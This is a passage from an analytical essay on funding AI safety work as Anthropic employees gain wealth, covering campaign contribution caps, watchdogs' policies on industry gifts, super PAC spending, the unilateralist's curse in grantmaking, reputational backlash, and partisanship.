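Anthropic now has about 5,300 employees, and only about 70 had given to campaigns by the end of March. If 500 of them each gave the maximum to one candidate, that campaign would receive $3.5 million. At Neyman's April figure of $700 a vote, that would buy 5,000 votes, more than Bores's losing margin of roughly 3,600. The listing could end the shortage of hard money in a few favoured races in 2028, but it would do much less for the many candidates these donors haven't heard of or don't like.

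Even in the favoured races, a campaign with 500 donors from one AI company would be easy to attack. Donors who work elsewhere would add money and help the campaign answer such attacks.

### Groups that can't take the money, or won't be offered it

Some of the charities that AI employees know best have to be careful about taking their money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it doesn't accept donations from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. In practice it has been stricter, turning down other gifts to protect its impartiality. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, doesn't currently accept gifts from employees of the leading AI companies either. Epoch AI takes money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts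 from the companies' employees.

Other groups would probably accept the money but may not be offered much. Transformer calls it reasonable to suspect that little will go to PauseAI, Evitable or MIRI, whose views are awkward for a company building advanced AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of declining to fund the group because of Anthropic's interests, but Coefficient may have had other reasons. MIRI also received $10 million from Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, so not all donors with ties to the company avoid its critics.

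Still, the growth of Anthropic's wealth has created a niche, barely visible in 2024, for donors with no stake in the AI industry. A watchdog that wants to stay independent of AI companies now has more rich potential donors but has to refuse many of them. A gift from someone without a stake is worth more to the watchdog than the same sum from an Anthropic engineer, and other new donors are less likely to make that gift unnecessary.

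The older money isn't entirely separate from the new money either. According to Pollard, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. If that nonprofit supports the same causes as Good Ventures, a crash in AI share prices would hurt both the field's largest funder and its newest donors. Kaufman told Transformer that such a crash wouldn't lead to demands for the return of past grants, as FTX's collapse did. But groups that had hired on the strength of expected gifts would be short of money, and donors whose income comes from outside AI would be among the few able to help.

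### What large political gifts replace

Large donors have funded lobbying much faster than Anthropic's wealth has reached research charities. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, so the July gift took its total above $100 million, up to 40% of it from Anthropic.

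For ordinary lobbying, this money almost completely replaces small gifts. A $5,000 donation to Public First Action pays for the same staff and advertising as Anthropic's money, which is 8,000 times larger. The group can also enter areas that had few funders in 2024. In July it launched a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). That is a large sum for a neglected area, but one group's campaign can't replace conservative organisations that reach their own conclusions about AI, and such organisations may not want to be linked to Anthropic's money.

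The gifts are less useful in elections. An Anthropic spokesperson said the July donation couldn't be used to influence any federal, state or local race, according to 中财网's *Anthropic再捐2000万支持AI监管政策* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The restriction matters only to the extent that the gift exceeds what the group would have spent on non-election work anyway. If it would have spent $20 million of unrestricted money on lobbying, it can pay for the lobbying with Anthropic's gift and free the unrestricted money for its allied political committees.

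Some of Anthropic's staff have personally funded election spending. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Amodei and five employees gave more than $2.2 million to the Public First super PAC, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story. The larger figure presumably includes the $1 million.

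Neyman guesses that a super PAC's dollar does a quarter as much as a dollar given early to a campaign. If that's right, Amodei's $1 million was worth about $250,000 of early campaign money, which 36 people giving $7,000 each could have matched. The whole $2.2 million was worth about as much as gifts from 79 such people. Large donors therefore matter, but a fairly small group of committed individuals can match them in any one race.

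Before the midterms, AI companies, their leaders and their investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That total includes donors on both sides of the argument over regulation. No amount of super PAC money can pay a candidate's staff or add to a campaign's early fundraising total.

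### The niches in 2024 and now

In the table, "open" means a good project of this kind would still have trouble finding a large funder, and "narrower" means a large funder could now plausibly pay for it. The ratings for late 2026 are judgments, and the Anthropic money could change several of them after May 2027.

| Niche | 2024 | Late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts to candidates | Open | Open, but narrower in a few favoured races | Every donor faces the same cap, and donor-advised funds can't give; Anthropic employees have begun to |
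| Lobbying and advocacy | Open at groups without a large funder | Narrower; closed at the largest groups | Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action |
| Groups that need many donors, or donors outside the AI industry | Open | Open, and probably wider | Transformer reports that METR and Tarbell refuse some AI industry money |
| Policy work outside the US | Open | Open | Coefficient said in 2025 that European groups benefit from European funders; most of the new money is American |
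| Right-of-centre AI policy | Open | Narrower | Good Ventures considers grants case by case; Baeza Garcia reports a $15 million project |
| Digital minds | Open | Narrower; mostly small or late requests remain | Good Ventures has reopened the subject, and Longview has run two grant rounds |
| Macrostrategy | Open | Narrower | Good Ventures considers grants case by case, and Coefficient Giving supports some outside work |
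| Lightcone | Open | Open | Coefficient still appeared unwilling to recommend grants in December 2025 |
| MIRI | Open | Closed for the next few years | Moskovitz's $10 million and roughly tripled reserves |
| Technical research at established groups | Open where Coefficient was slow | Mostly closed | Technical grants rose from $46 million to $157 million in a year, with far more committed in 2026 |
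| Small and early grants | Open | Narrower for projects that apply to funds; open for people known only to colleagues | The Transformative AI Fund and Manifund make such grants, but Coefficient's typical governance grant starts at $200,000 |
| Urgent grants | Open | Narrower | Manifund can pay within a week of a recommendation, but larger rounds still take months |

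## Can giving where others decline do harm?

Donors who look for niches will often find projects that other funders have turned down. Some of those funders could not legally make the grant, and others had no time to consider it. But some read the proposal, asked around and concluded that the work was bad. The applicant may not know why a funder declined, and has little reason to emphasize that it might have been the quality of the work.

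*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, by a part-time grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), gives examples of why the fund has turned down applications. One academic described their proposed line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told the grantmaker that it was common. Another applicant had already received a research grant and produced no results and no explanation. In the worst cases, the grantmaker found problems such as credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Other funders and private donors later funded many of the projects described. Some donors said they gave because they were sure the LTFF would fund the project anyway and they could do it faster, but in several cases the LTFF had already declined.

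### The unilateralist's curse

Bad projects can find a backer even when every donor is careful and means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why with a simple model. Several donors consider the same project, and any one of them can fund it alone. Each estimates its value with some random error and funds it if the estimate is above zero. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one of N donors funds a project whose true value is V is

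P = 1 − Φ(−V)^N

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a donor's error is below x. For a project with a true value of −1, each donor has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. With ten donors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.841^10, or about 82%.

| True value of the project | One donor | Four donors | Ten donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 77% | 98% |
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 82% |
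| −2 | 2% | 9% | 21% |

No donor in the model is biased, but the most optimistic one decides whether a project gets funded, much as the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win an auction. This problem gets worse with more donors, so it will grow if thousands of Anthropic employees start choosing projects for themselves.

The curse is weaker when a project needs several donors. If five of the ten must agree to fund the project with a value of −1, the chance that it goes ahead falls to about 1%. A donor who can pay a researcher's whole salary should therefore worry about the curse much more than one who gives $3,500 to a campaign that needs hundreds of other donors.

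Donors can also protect themselves by demanding more of a project before they fund it. Bostrom and colleagues consider four donors judging projects that are as likely to be bad as good, with values that vary about as much as the donors' errors in estimating them. They calculate that the donors do best when each funds only projects that look better than +1. The chance that at least one of them funds a project with a true value of −1 then falls from 50% to 9%, while a project with a true value of +1 still has a 94% chance of being funded.

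Another approach is for each donor to consider when their own decision matters, which is only when nobody else will fund the project. In that case, the others presumably thought less of it, which is a reason to hold back. But if everyone holds back for this reason, the lack of other funding no longer shows what they thought of the project, and each donor should go back to trusting their own view.

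*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* calculates how often people who reason this way should act. If 15 people are each right about a project 75% of the time, someone who likes it should act only about 15% of the time. A bad project then goes ahead a little over 40% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own judgment, but a good project is left undone 18% of the time. A majority vote would make either mistake less than 2% of the time, so donors do far better by talking to each other than by guessing what the others think.

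In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, also recommends asking the grantmakers who might know something. Few donors seem to do this. The LTFF grantmaker wrote that other funders often don't think to ask whether the fund has rejected a project.

### How much a refusal should count

Suppose a donor thinks a project has a 50% chance of being good, and a fund that judges projects on merit would accept 70% of good ones and 20% of bad ones. The table shows how the donor's estimate should change after a refusal. The figures are illustrative.

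| What the donor learns | Chance that the project is good |
|---|---|
| No funder has looked at it | 50% |
| The fund declined it on merit | 27% |
| The fund declined it, and turns away 60% of all projects without judging them | 44% |
| Three funds declined it on merit, each making its own judgment | 5% |
| Three funds declined it, but two of them followed the first | 27% |

A refusal that has nothing to do with merit should leave the estimate at 50%. A private foundation can't give to a political candidate, so the fact that it hasn't is no evidence against the candidate. The same is true when a proposal is too small for a funder to read. But a donor should ask who else was free to give. If people who follow AI policy closely could have given to a candidate and chose not to, their decision is some evidence against the candidate.

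A donor may also learn little more from several funders' refusals than from one. A commenter on *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems*, a 2026 discussion of how Anthropic donors should give, pointed out that the existing funds share many values and views. The commenter thought that sending new donors to those funds limits both the harm and the good they can do. The LTFF grantmaker similarly said that well-coordinated funders may be more likely to make the same mistakes.

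The unilateralist's curse is only one consideration. According to a reply under *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, scattered funders will support some projects that nobody should fund, and central funders will miss some that are worth funding. It isn't obvious which error is larger. Bostrom and colleagues accept that people who defied their peers may have done more good than harm over history, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as a possible example. If something else already makes people too reluctant to act alone, the curse may bring the amount of independent action closer to the right level. This was plausibly true of AI safety in 2024, which had one dominant funder and few others.

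The LTFF grantmaker reports one case where caution would have been a mistake. While the grantmaker was looking into some minor worries about an applicant, another funder went ahead with funding, apparently without the same checks, and none of the worries came true.

### Wasted money and actual harm

How much harm a bad grant does depends on what the project does. Most failed grants only waste resources. If a donor pays for three months of useless research, the money and the researcher's time are lost, but nobody else is much worse off.

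A commenter on the LTFF grantmaker's post, who had worked on the prediction-market site Manifold, gave two examples of 100 projects each to show when funders should be careful. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest do almost nothing, so funding them all yields about +600. In the second, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, so funding them all yields −1,000. A review that blocked every harmful project but also half of the best ones would lower the expected total from 600 to 500 in the first example but raise it from −1,000 to +1,000 in the second.

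The commenter thought AI safety was more like the first set, because the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm and don't always look promising at the start. The startup accelerator Y Combinator had turned Manifold down before the Astral Codex Ten grants programme backed it. This example is a single success recounted by someone involved in it. The commenter also admitted that impact is much harder to measure in this field than in business.

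Some AI safety projects could do real damage. The LTFF rejected one application because its grantmakers couldn't tell how the work differed from research that only makes AI more capable. One commenter worried about funding combative outreach that puts people off, or someone with poor judgment about what is dangerous to publish. Stein-Perlman tells new grantmakers to fear any plan that amounts to "empower this sketchy person and hope they do good things."

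The risk of harm also depends on whether anyone will check the work later. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a chemist whose software finds a promising malaria drug but flags possible side effects. The chemist should pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. A small grant for a first experiment is similar if the researcher will have to convince another funder before doing much more, though no later funder can undo the publication of a dangerous method. Armstrong thinks the curse does deserve serious attention where an action carries a small risk of disaster, regulation is weak or the technology is new, and he expected all three to apply to future AI.

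### Embarrassing other groups

A funder that refuses a grant for fear of embarrassment may still think the work is good, but its refusal can be a sign that the grant would hurt groups that had no part in it. Moskovitz thought some of the work he dropped put a burden on the whole effective altruism movement, and he hoped more funders would share it. The commenter who replied that other funders might be less careful was thinking of FTX, which had quickly funded things that looked bad and, in the commenter's view, were bad. Open Philanthropy's reputation had suffered too. Moskovitz wrote that having FTX as a second big funder hadn't protected him, because outsiders saw him as another follower of its founder's worldview.

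The best evidence on how blame spreads comes from criminal justice, which Open Philanthropy funded until 2021. San Franciscans linked Moskovitz to Chesa Boudin because of a 2019 grant. Moskovitz didn't name the recipient, but it was probably Real Justice PAC, which works to elect reform-minded prosecutors. Open Philanthropy recommended $750,000 for the group that October, paid into an account that could be used only outside California. It had also recommended that Cari Tuna personally give the group $350,000 for the 2018 races, again only outside California, and $50,000 in April 2019 for work in New York state.

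*Chesa Boudin*, a page on LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people and organisations, says Real Justice PAC sponsored a committee against Boudin's recall. It also says Tuna and Moskovitz founded the PAC, but Open Philanthropy's grant pages show only that they gave it money. If this is the group Moskovitz meant, a formal ban on spending the money in California did little to stop people in San Francisco from blaming him.

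A second funder doesn't necessarily draw blame away from the first either. According to the Capital Research Center, a conservative research group, reporters looking for a hidden donor in an Oregon election settled on Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's political arm had given $6.3 million to an organisation involved, but Moskovitz's representatives said none of his money had paid for the Oregon work and that he supplied a minority of the organisation's funding. The center pointed to Mark Zuckerberg's advocacy group as another large donor only later, after reporters had already suspected Moskovitz. The Capital Research Center (2022) also said Moskovitz was partly to blame for rising crime because he supported progressive prosecutors.

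A funder can still be criticised for its grants in a field years after leaving it. In 2026, Fox News attacked Coefficient Giving for criminal justice and immigration grants, although Coefficient said it had stopped making such grants in 2021 and had moved its criminal justice work to a separate organisation, Just Impact. One of the grants was for only $24,000, to a group that campaigns to abolish the immigration enforcement agency ICE, and the article quoted what the group posted on Instagram in 2026.

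Others had replied to Moskovitz that nearly all the hostile coverage concerned work he was still funding, but these cases complicate that reply. Reporters had criticized Open Philanthropy's main AI policy work, including its support for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. But the press pays most attention to large sums and powerful people, so the lack of stories about digital minds in 2024 may only show that the field was small. Critics can also return to an old grant years later, as happened with the Fox article. Moskovitz accepted that the attacks would continue and said he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations.

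Unusual work can also improve a movement's reputation. Habryka argued that such work had attracted donors such as Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Moskovitz doubted that they would have stayed away without it, and neither he nor Habryka had evidence that could settle the question.

Few reporters would have written about the $24,000 grant if it had come from an unknown engineer, but a donor's obscurity doesn't protect the rest of the field. News articles still described Lighthaven as an effective altruism venue after Open Philanthropy had declined to fund it. A donor should therefore weigh the damage a gift could do to other groups, even though the donor would suffer none of it.

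### Backlash against AI money

Political gifts can do this kind of damage more quickly, because opponents are paid to look for it. Money became much of the story in the Bores race. Nichols (2026), in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center of the AI Storm*, wrote that the fight over Bores had drawn more attention than anything else in the contest, even though Bores's rivals included a Kennedy and one of Donald Trump's best-known critics. The New York Times called the race an "AI Proxy Fight."

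The public's dislike of the AI industry extends to money spent in favour of stricter rules. Sledge treats Public First, which has money from Anthropic, as part of the same industry as Leading the Future, one that is trying to decide who wins elections. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despise the building of data centres and AI systems that nobody asked for. Voters who agree with him may not care which AI company wanted which rules.

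Backlash is especially harmful because it can happen whether or not the candidate wins. Suppose donors together had raised Bores's chance of winning by ten percentage points, and his winning would have made Congress 2% better, as Neyman guessed. The expected improvement would then be 0.2%, leaving aside Bores's later career. If all the money had also made the rest of Congress 0.2% worse on AI, that would have cancelled the improvement. Nobody has measured either effect. But most of the anger was about super PACs spending millions, so someone who gives a candidate $7,000 probably adds very little to it, unless the donation record names an AI company as the donor's employer.

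### Does the money make AI safety partisan?

The candidates AI safety donors know best, Bores and Wiener, are both Democrats. In a late-2025 discussion of where to give, one participant worried that every candidate who made AI safety a major focus was a Democrat, and that funding their campaigns could polarise the issue. The recommendations in that discussion may have added to the problem by listing Bores and Wiener with moderate Democrats who might win Republican seats, partly to oppose Trump. A Republican legislator who saw donations to everyone on the list could reasonably conclude that AI safety was a Democratic cause.

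The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether this is happening. Sledge describes the backlash against AI super PACs as bipartisan, which suggests that voters haven't split neatly by party. But anger over data centres helped Democrats win Congress, which gives them a reason to claim the issue as their own. Most of Public First's new allies from the races Gage lists are also Democrats, even though the network supported both parties. A better test would be whether the share of Republican legislators who sponsor and vote for AI safety bills falls after 2026.

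The obvious remedy is to give to both parties, as Public First did. The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, will suggest Republican candidates to donors who ask. But Republicans who care about the issue are hard to find. Someone in the 2025 discussion used an AI model to look for statements by Senator Mike Rounds and found a remark about biological risks from AI. Rounds had also said, however, that America had to lead in AI so that its "warriors" had every advantage. A donor who backs such a candidate only for balance may end up working against the policies they want.

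The small share of criminal justice funding that went to conservatives gave Coefficient an answer to its critics but didn't change how they saw it. Open Philanthropy gave about $130 million to the cause, of which $612,000, or less than 0.5%, went to the American Conservative Union. When Fox News attacked Coefficient, a spokesperson could cite that support and a bipartisan 2018 reform law that Trump signed. The article mentioned both but still called the recipients primarily far left.

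An individual can cheaply do better than 0.5%. Someone who gives $7,000 to a Democrat can give the same to a Republican who supports similar AI rules, ideally in a primary for a safe Republican seat, where the choice is between two Republicans. That gives at least one Republican a reason to see AI rules as something both parties can support.

### Finding out why a funder said no

Donors can learn a good deal by asking the applicant first:

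- Which funders have seen this proposal, and when?
- What reason did each of them give, and can you forward the message?
- Did anyone who funded you before decline to renew, and what had you produced by then?
- Is the decision urgent, and if so, when did you learn of the deadline?
- May I talk to those funders about you?

The question about urgency is included because donors who pay quickly can attract people who want to avoid scrutiny. Stein-Perlman warns grantmakers not to reward applicants for waiting until a request is urgent.

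Funders have good reasons not to answer fully. The LTFF grantmaker explains that some of the information is confidential, that writing up each refusal takes time, and that good applicants might stay away if they expected the fund to share criticism of them. Short questions that a funder can answer without giving details are therefore more likely to work:

- Did someone assess the proposal, or was it outside your scope or too small?
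- If you had no legal, reputational or staffing limits, would you have funded it?
- Did you reach your own view, or did you rely on another funder's?
- Would you be worried if someone else paid for it?

The last question separates a project that just missed the fund's bar from one that could do harm. The LTFF grantmaker says the most common reason for rejection is that the expected results don't justify the cost, and a donor who knows the work well may reasonably disagree. A funder who says "I can't tell you why, but please don't" is giving a much stronger warning.

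Funders could make these checks routine. A participant in *Discussion about AI safety funding FB transcript* proposed a trusted third party who would know about every rejected proposal and answer questions from cautious funders, without opening the whole record to everyone. Until such a service exists, a donor may get no reply. If the worst likely outcome is a wasted $5,000, the donor can reasonably go ahead on their own judgment. If the project could hurt other people, the donor should wait until someone who has turned it down is willing to talk.
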